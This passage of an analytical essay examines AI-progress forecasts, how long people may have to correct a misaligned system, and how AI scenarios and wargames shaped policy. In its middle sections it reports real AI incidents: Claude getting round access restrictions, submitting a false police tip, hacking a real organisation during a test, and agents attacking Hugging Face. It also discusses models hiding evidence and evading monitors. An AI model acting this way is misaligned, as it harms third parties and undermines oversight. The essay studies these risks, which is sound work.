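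Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Released models are a poor substitute for that evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that they could be read as showing a single jump with no lasting change of pace, a reading that only the unreleased models rule out.

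The cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size, because the gain from a new training method may run out, whereas AI that does research can help produce the next gain. METR guesses that AI's contribution to research explains about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, but thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, also found strong signs of acceleration, in three of four measures of AI ability, but traced it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. These improved two to three times as fast as other models.

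Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. A rough version of the sum takes 80% of the extra speed in METR's estimate:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

They estimate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 at under 4%. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

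| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
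| Run the group's full model, keeping only futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods rely heavily on data from one company, so an error in those data could shift several dates together. The group's forecasts have also changed so often that a government planning around them would have had to change its plans three times in a year. In December 2025 the group's new model put the automation of coding years later than the old one had. A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

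### What twice the speed does to a window

Suppose that a response window opens when AI reaches one level of ability and closes when it reaches a higher one, and that the gap between them is worth 12 months of progress at the old rate. If progress is twice as fast:

12 months ÷ 2 = 6 months

*AI 2027* already assumes in its three-month figure that AI makes research at least 25 times faster. METR's result describes a much earlier stage, so it is no reason to halve that figure in the same way, to six weeks.

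The simple halving also assumes that the new speed stays constant. After three months at double speed, AI has covered half the gap, and six months' worth of progress at the old rate remains. The rest of the window depends on what happens next:

3 + (6 ÷ 3) = 5 months if progress speeds up to three times the old rate

3 + (6 ÷ 1) = 9 months if it falls back to the old rate

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why either could happen. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI gets better through more computing power and through better software, and only the software side has sped up. To double overall progress, software therefore has to improve more than twice as fast, and she uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and labour matter equally, the increase in labour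 has to be the square of the increase in software progress:

2² = 4 times, or 3² = 9 times

Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so they need even more labour after several months at the faster pace. Cotra very tentatively estimates about ten times as much, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally. On this account, AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at double the old rate. If the help levels off, progress slows, as in the nine-month case. If better AI increases the help faster than discoveries get harder, progress keeps accelerating. Cotra thinks researchers will probably get faster still as AI improves.

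Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Extra labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress without causing a shortage of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strictest theories of such a bottleneck. A shortage could still appear later, although Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Earlier automation mainly changes when a response window opens, while a self-accelerating takeoff makes the window shorter.

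Even if the time available did halve, the time needed probably wouldn't. Take the invented company that had 90 days available and needed 120, half of them for the repair. Suppose that AI cuts the repair from 60 days to 30 but people confirm, decide and act at the same speed as before:

60 + 30 = 90 days needed, against 45 available

The company is now 45 days late, up from 30. The assumption about the repair may also be optimistic, because the company's fastest AI researcher could be the system under suspicion, as Agent-4 was in *AI 2027*.

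### How accurate the forecasts have been

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that the quantities they had predicted were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%.

The average conceals large differences between predictions, so someone could make the scenario look accurate or inaccurate by choosing a single measure. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on METR's time horizons was either 1.04 or 0.66 times as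 fast as predicted, depending on whether the comparison uses the curve the authors' model implied or the one they had published by mistake.

In February the authors also judged that AI was speeding up software research less than they had predicted. In November they put this same quantity five months ahead of schedule. The scenario can therefore be behind schedule on most measures but ahead on the one that matters most for takeoff speed.

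Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions. He considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace. Other forecasters generally did worse. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd himself predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

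Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. If that pattern continues, AI may improve faster than people expect while institutions change as slowly as usual and so have less time to respond.

The speed of AI progress becomes harder to measure as AI approaches the abilities that matter most. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March, METR had already estimated this task length at 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

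66 ÷ 5.3 = 12.5, or about 3.6 doublings

At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, the interval covers more than 14 months of progress, several times as long as the window in *AI 2027*.

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, has a good reputation, but its accuracy is less precisely documented. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that a reader who missed the date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". That is high praise for a forecast made before ChatGPT existed, but it is an overall impression from someone who helped write the next scenario, not a count of hits and misses. The 2021 scenario also stopped before 2027, so it never reached the point where people discover a misaligned system and try to correct it.

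These successes say more about the authors' ability to forecast technology than about the length of a response window. Suppose that someone is unsure whether windows last days or months. The right way to update is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the early successes if windows last months ÷ chance of the early successes if windows last days)

Revenue and test scores in 2026 would probably look about the same in either case, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Accurate early predictions do make the scenario's dates more credible, but its authors consider the story after 2026 much less grounded.

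### How long it takes to notice

Companies' reports of misbehaviour by their own models give some real figures for detection. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal.

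In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Another incident took much longer to find. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a July search of about 141,000 transcripts found three similar incidents but missed this one, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Victims weren't a reliable source of warnings either,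 since *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three companies affected in the first incidents hadn't noticed.

Anthropic then ran a much wider search. An automatic scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, so the wider search took less than six weeks. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, which suggests that the time taken to find an incident depends heavily on whether anyone is looking.

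In *AI 2027*, a two-month delay would do serious harm. If OpenBrain's researchers had written their memo in November instead of September, and the committee had again taken a month to decide, it would have voted in December, when the time to correct mistakes was running out.

A real crisis could go faster or slower than these cases. A false tip that ends up in a spam folder gives people little reason to hurry, whereas signs that a company's best model is deceiving it would get immediate attention. But Claude left readable records and apparently did not try to hide them, while a system like Agent-4 might tamper with its logs. Anthropic also relied on Claude to review 9.2 million of Claude's own transcripts, which is sensible at that scale but would be much riskier if the reviewer shared the fault or wanted to protect the other copies.

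The known delays are also biased towards short ones, because an incident that nobody has found yet has no recorded delay. Averaging the two-month and seven-month delays would therefore give a poor estimate of how long detection usually takes.

These cases provide even less evidence about decisions. Anthropic responded to the October findings by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations, which was probably inconvenient but didn't require it to give up its best model or its lead over a rival. The cases show that a company can take months to notice a problem, and that it may act once it does if acting requires little sacrifice.

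### What nobody has measured

The moment when correction becomes impossible is the hardest of the missing inputs to measure. In *AI 2027* it depends on how much officials trust Agent-5, and no test score measures that. A company could find out how dependent it had become on its AI systems by switching them off for a day and recording which work stopped. That test would not show whether its leaders would still be willing to switch off a system that gave them excellent advice and strongly advised them not to switch it off.

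It is also unknown how clear the evidence of misalignment will be. Even a fairly simple question can be ambiguous, as the dispute over Anthropic's speed shows. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra summarises as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 includes values above and below two. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while the company had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

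This disagreement arose even though the company was cooperating and had defined the threshold in advance. Misalignment has no comparable number, and a misaligned system might be trying to mislead the people measuring it. Researchers can plant a fault in a model and time how long others take to find it, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one a very capable system has chosen to hide.

Some relevant facts could in principle be measured but remain unpublished, such as how much computing power a company devotes to alignment. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

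The least measurable part of an AI scenario is what leaders will do when the evidence is ambiguous and stopping would mean losing their lead. Their past decisions offer some guidance, but few have involved stakes that high. Role-play may be more useful here than for any other missing input, although Green's experiments tested it on much more familiar disputes.

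## How scenarios and games have influenced policy debate

Scenarios and games may affect what leaders do as well as help to predict it. A minister who reads *AI 2027* might come to expect a response window of months, pay for an emergency shutdown system, and be better prepared when a real warning arrives. People call each of these steps influence, but each needs its own evidence. The minister could disbelieve the story, or believe it and do nothing. The shutdown system could also be a waste of money if the country actually needed a way to confirm the warning.

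### The vice president reads *AI 2027*

Many people have read *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that it "blew up bigger than expected". Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, recommends it on the scenario's own website, though he adds that nobody has a crystal ball. Douthat (May 2025) questioned Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, which ran under a headline about total AI domination.

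Six days later, Douthat's podcast carried an interview with Vice President JD Vance, recorded in Rome after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV. The interview covered many subjects besides AI, including immigration, trade and Vance's Catholicism, according to the summary in Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Vance said he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

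That closely resembles the Oversight Committee's dilemma in *AI 2027*, but Vance may not have got it from there. The argument about China was common in Washington long before the scenario came out. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, two months before publication, Vance said that worrying about safety would not win the AI future.

It is also hard to see any effect of *AI 2027* on what the administration did next. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race", which aimed mainly at faster development. A year after the interview, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) still found it unclear how the vice president's views would translate into policy. By then Vance had also praised what he had read of Pope Leo's long letter on the dangers of AI, according to Inquirer's *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'*. Anyone crediting *AI 2027*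 with a later change in his position would have to rule out the letter's influence.

### Do players change their minds?

Games might be better than documents at changing beliefs, because players spend hours making decisions and seeing them go wrong. One of the two stated purposes of the game Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe it has been effective at showing players how complex the subject is, but their review of 43 games contains no measurements of players' views before and after playing. They say a separate evaluation of participants is forthcoming.

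The three facilitators report that running the games changed their own minds. They became significantly more worried about an AI race, and especially about a war that starts because one country fears another's AI. They became more willing to accept China "winning" the race, provided an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They also came to think policymakers need proposals that would work in many different futures, and they say they now swing between optimism and pessimism.

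These changes may be sensible, but the facilitators had spent almost 200 hours watching a game whose rules encourage races. Their worry probably came partly from the players' behaviour, such as how rarely they kept agreements, and partly from assumptions the facilitators had written into the rules.

Changes in players' views over the years are also hard to interpret, because later players already knew more about AI when they started. ChatGPT came out halfway through the series, so a player who was more worried in 2024 than in 2021 might have become so even without playing the game.

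A fair test would invite twice as many people as the game needs, choose half at random to play, and ask everyone the same questions a month later, including how long people would have to correct a misaligned AI. The organisers could also tell some groups that the window in their game lasts three weeks and others that it lasts nine months. If players from the three-week games later expected real windows to be shorter, they would have absorbed a number the organisers made up. The experiments on imagining elections and illnesses make this a serious possibility.

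### Laws, plans and hearings

It is hard to find public examples of a law or government plan that cites an AI scenario or game as a reason for a decision. Officials attended RAND's exercises, but its published reports describe what participants wanted during the session, not what they did back at work.

Congress took up the loss of control over AI in the autumn of 2026, for reasons that had little to do with scenarios. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, attributes the alarm to warnings that week from people inside Anthropic that AI could end humanity. Later that month, Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee at a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, *Rogue AI*, 2026).

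Kokotajlo's five-minute statement, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, mentions neither of his group's major scenarios. He argued from a real incident in which about a thousand AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they knew this was outside their assigned tasks. He said he feared that if the same thing happened in a year or two with far more capable systems, "we may not notice until it is too late".

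That is a claim about when the response window opens, and he gave three reasons for it. AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so their good behaviour in tests is becoming weaker evidence. Their written reasoning is becoming less informative. They are also getting so good at hacking that they might be able to hide the evidence of what they have done. He asked for much more transparency, complaining that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents and had only six days on the premises. He also wanted AI companies to cut the share of their computing power that they use for AI research from around half to perhaps 10%.

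*AI 2027* contains all three of these worries, and its fame may have helped Kokotajlo get the invitation. But he had also forecast AI progress at OpenAI and resigned in protest, which would be reason enough to invite him. A real attack was probably more persuasive to senators than a fictional one, because they didn't first have to accept anyone's assumptions about 2027.

The clearest decision anyone has linked to these scenarios is a small one. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he recently recommended grants to organisations developing technology that would let the United States and China check each other's datacentres. The AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown depends on this technology. But Alexander helped write the plan, so in this case the scenario influenced one of its own contributors.

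### Proud Prophet

The best-known claim that a game changed policy is about Proud Prophet, which the National Defense University in Washington ran in June 1983. According to an archive catalogue, *Twentieth Century War Games*, the participants included the State Department, the CIA, teams from many of the main military commands and an officer nominated by each service chief. The organisers wanted to test proposals and strategies for responding to the Soviet military build-up.

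According to the political scientist Paul Bracken, who took part, players tried the strategies of the time, including limited nuclear strikes meant to make the Soviet Union back down. The Soviet side retaliated instead, and the game ended in a full nuclear war that killed half a billion people. Bracken also says that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger secretly played his own part, and that the Reagan administration afterwards gave up its most reckless ideas and toned down its language about nuclear war.

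If Bracken's account is right, Proud Prophet was unusually well placed to influence policy, because the person who had to change his mind was playing. But Bracken published the account almost thirty years later, and he had been involved in the event whose importance he was describing. The very short catalogue entry mentions neither Weinberger nor any effect on policy.

Reagan had other reasons to change his tone. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. In November a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed some Soviet officials, who feared it might be cover for a real attack. And in April 1982, more than a year before the game, Reagan had already said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

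The claim that Proud Prophet influenced policy would be much stronger if historians found a document from the second half of 1983 in which Weinberger or his staff changed a war plan and gave the game as the reason. Without one, the game may plausibly have contributed to the change, but nobody can say how much, and there is even less basis for saying it prevented a war. The Hoover Institution says wargames have a long history of influencing policy, but the other cases deserve the same scrutiny, since the evidence is this uncertain even for a famous one.

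### From forecasting to recommending

The AI Futures Project presented *AI 2027* as a forecast and said it was not a recommendation. In July 2026 it published its recommendations in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it says is not a forecast. The group wants the United States and China to agree on a slowdown that each can verify, with AI research made public and many companies advancing together.

The authors expect AI companies to build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years and say they are uncertain how much time remains. Their story still needed specific dates, and in it the 2029 deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he expected superintelligence sooner than 2030, which was the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, who led the project.

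In *AI 2027*, people have about three months to correct a misaligned system. The new plan is meant to give them years by stopping AI development at a level where mistakes can still be fixed. According to Alexander, from the mid-2030s the two countries hold AI at about the level of the best human experts. These systems might be misaligned, but they run in datacentres so well secured that copying their weights out over the network would take decades, and systems from other companies and countries watch everything they do. The monitored systems work on alignment, and people use whatever turns out to be trustworthy. Alexander says this stage lasts about ten years, but the dates in the scenario leave only about five.

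The delay can't go on forever. Alexander gives several reasons, and two of them would put a new closing date on the window:

- **The deal could collapse.** The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, while the treaties limiting American and Russian warheads held for a few decades.
- **Somebody could cheat.** The authors think inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. A secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence.

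All of these durations are assumptions, as they were in *AI 2027*, and so is the American government's decision to adopt the plan. The authors write that the plan succeeds "only in the nick of time". TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company's column about the plan, reports that they put the chance of the plan happening at 3 to 15%, and the chance of continuing to race at 25 to 50%. Kokotajlo acknowledged to Axios that their audience would probably not listen, but thought it was still good to recommend what would actually help.

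### Would a delay really give people more time?

Suppose that governments did listen. That would be an enormous influence on a decision, but it might still be a bad decision.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if governments agree to restrain AI while computing power keeps growing, and the agreement then collapses, takeoff could be much faster than if nobody had slowed down. This hardly matters to somebody who thinks the present path has a 99% chance of ending in extinction, because things can't get much worse, but it matters a great deal to somebody who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a shortage of computing power would otherwise have kept takeoff slow.

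As an invented example, suppose that takeoff would have lasted a year without the deal and goes ten times faster after the deal collapses:

12 months ÷ 10 = about 5 weeks

People would have gained several years before the crisis but lost most of the time to correct mistakes once it began. Whether they would be better off depends on how they used the extra years. If alignment research had gone well, a repair that once needed four months might need only two weeks, so five weeks would be more than enough. If it hadn't, they would be worse off than the committee in *AI 2027*.

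The AI Futures Project's answer to this problem is what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its datacentres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working without regular coded messages from China. China's datacentres in Canada would be similarly exposed to the United States. Neither side could then gain by breaking the deal, because the other would destroy or disable its computers.

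Dave Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable datacentres could make a crisis more dangerous. A country that expects to lose its computers has a reason to strike first, and a false alarm could start the destruction. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive an attack, but these datacentres wouldn't survive one. He also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient land rather than as countries with their own governments. He accepts that large datacentres are fairly easy to observe, but thinks the plan confuses being able to check a deal with being able to get one.

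Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he possibly regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, because it is easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. A government that had followed the scenario's order of events might have wasted a year or two waiting for a deal with China.

### The case for writing scenarios

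Supporters can cite these arguments as a success for scenario scrutiny. Larsen (2026) argues in *Plan A* that no rival proposal has had nearly as detailed a public test. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that the plan considers many options for the American government but leaves out taking over the AI companies, which the reader thought a frightened government would be quite likely to try.

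Alexander makes a more modest claim, that Plan A sets a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes banning datacentres or abandoning safety rules to beat China, voters can ask where that policy leads and whether the result would be better than Plan A. He also borrows an argument from the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that real change happens in a crisis and is shaped by the people who have a plan ready. A plan that nobody adopts in 2026 could still save months of work after a disaster. It could also be the wrong plan for that disaster, as Britain's flu strategy was for COVID-19.

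### Speculation, self-fulfilling prophecies and slipping dates

Soon after *AI 2027* came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described it as fiction, not science. Its month-by-month dates and precise numbers can make guesses look like measurements, and the dispute over its forecasting models showed how much depended on judgment. *AI 2027* describes its scenario as only one of many possible futures, but a busy official may remember the three months and forget that caveat.

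Another worry is that the scenario could help cause what it describes. The AI researcher Saffron Huang argued in April 2025 that making a frightening outcome seem unavoidable makes it more likely. An official who reads that China is two months behind could easily conclude that America must go faster, and Vance's answer to Douthat shows how readily people considering a pause think of China. But he had that concern before he read the scenario, and so did many others. The authors invited people to argue against their story and promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. *AI 2040* also partly addresses the worry by giving frightened officials an alternative to racing. Semafor reports that some of its critics, who support faster AI development, dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity, and that Kokotajlo replied that his group was "not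 exactly de-growthers" and wanted the benefits of growth without the risks.

The title of *AI 2027* also drew criticism. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said he expected AI at this level around 2030. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, complained that the authors should then rename the scenario, or at least correct it more prominently than in a footnote. On 22 November they added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year at publication, and that their medians had been somewhat later.

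The distinction is a real one. Suppose that a forecaster gives these invented chances for the arrival of superintelligence:

| 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 12% | 10% | 43% |

The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, because the chances don't add up to half until then:

20 + 15 + 12 + 10 = 57%

This forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that 2027 will pass without superintelligence, so that outcome wouldn't make the forecast wrong. Few people who see only the title would guess that. Krishnan still had a point despite this clarification about medians, because the authors' forecasts had moved later since publication.

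A year later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast earlier again. In the title of its November 2026 update, it said that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all". Officials who had stopped listening when the forecast slipped had little reason to start again after another revision, even though this one rested on much better evidence. A group that changes its forecast from 2027 to 2030 and back may be updating sensibly each time and still lose its audience. It might have kept more of that audience by publishing a range from the start.

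### Influence and accuracy

This attention is not evidence that *AI 2027* has the length of the response window right. People share a story because it is gripping or frightening, or because it supports what they already believe, and this one would have been just as gripping if real windows lasted two weeks or two years. Vance presumably had no private information about how long a misaligned system would stay correctable, so his reading the scenario is not evidence for a three-month window.

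More accurate exercises do not always have more influence on policy. The British government mostly ignored Exercise Cygnus, which correctly identified the country's weaknesses, while American officials cited Millennium Challenge, whose ending the organisers had largely scripted.

A scenario that succeeds as a warning can look like a failed forecast. If *AI 2027* frightened the United States and China into agreeing to slow down, superintelligence would not arrive in 2027 or 2028, no committee would vote on Agent-4, and critics could list the failed predictions. Its authors would welcome the slowdown, but they would find it very hard to prove that the scenario had caused it.
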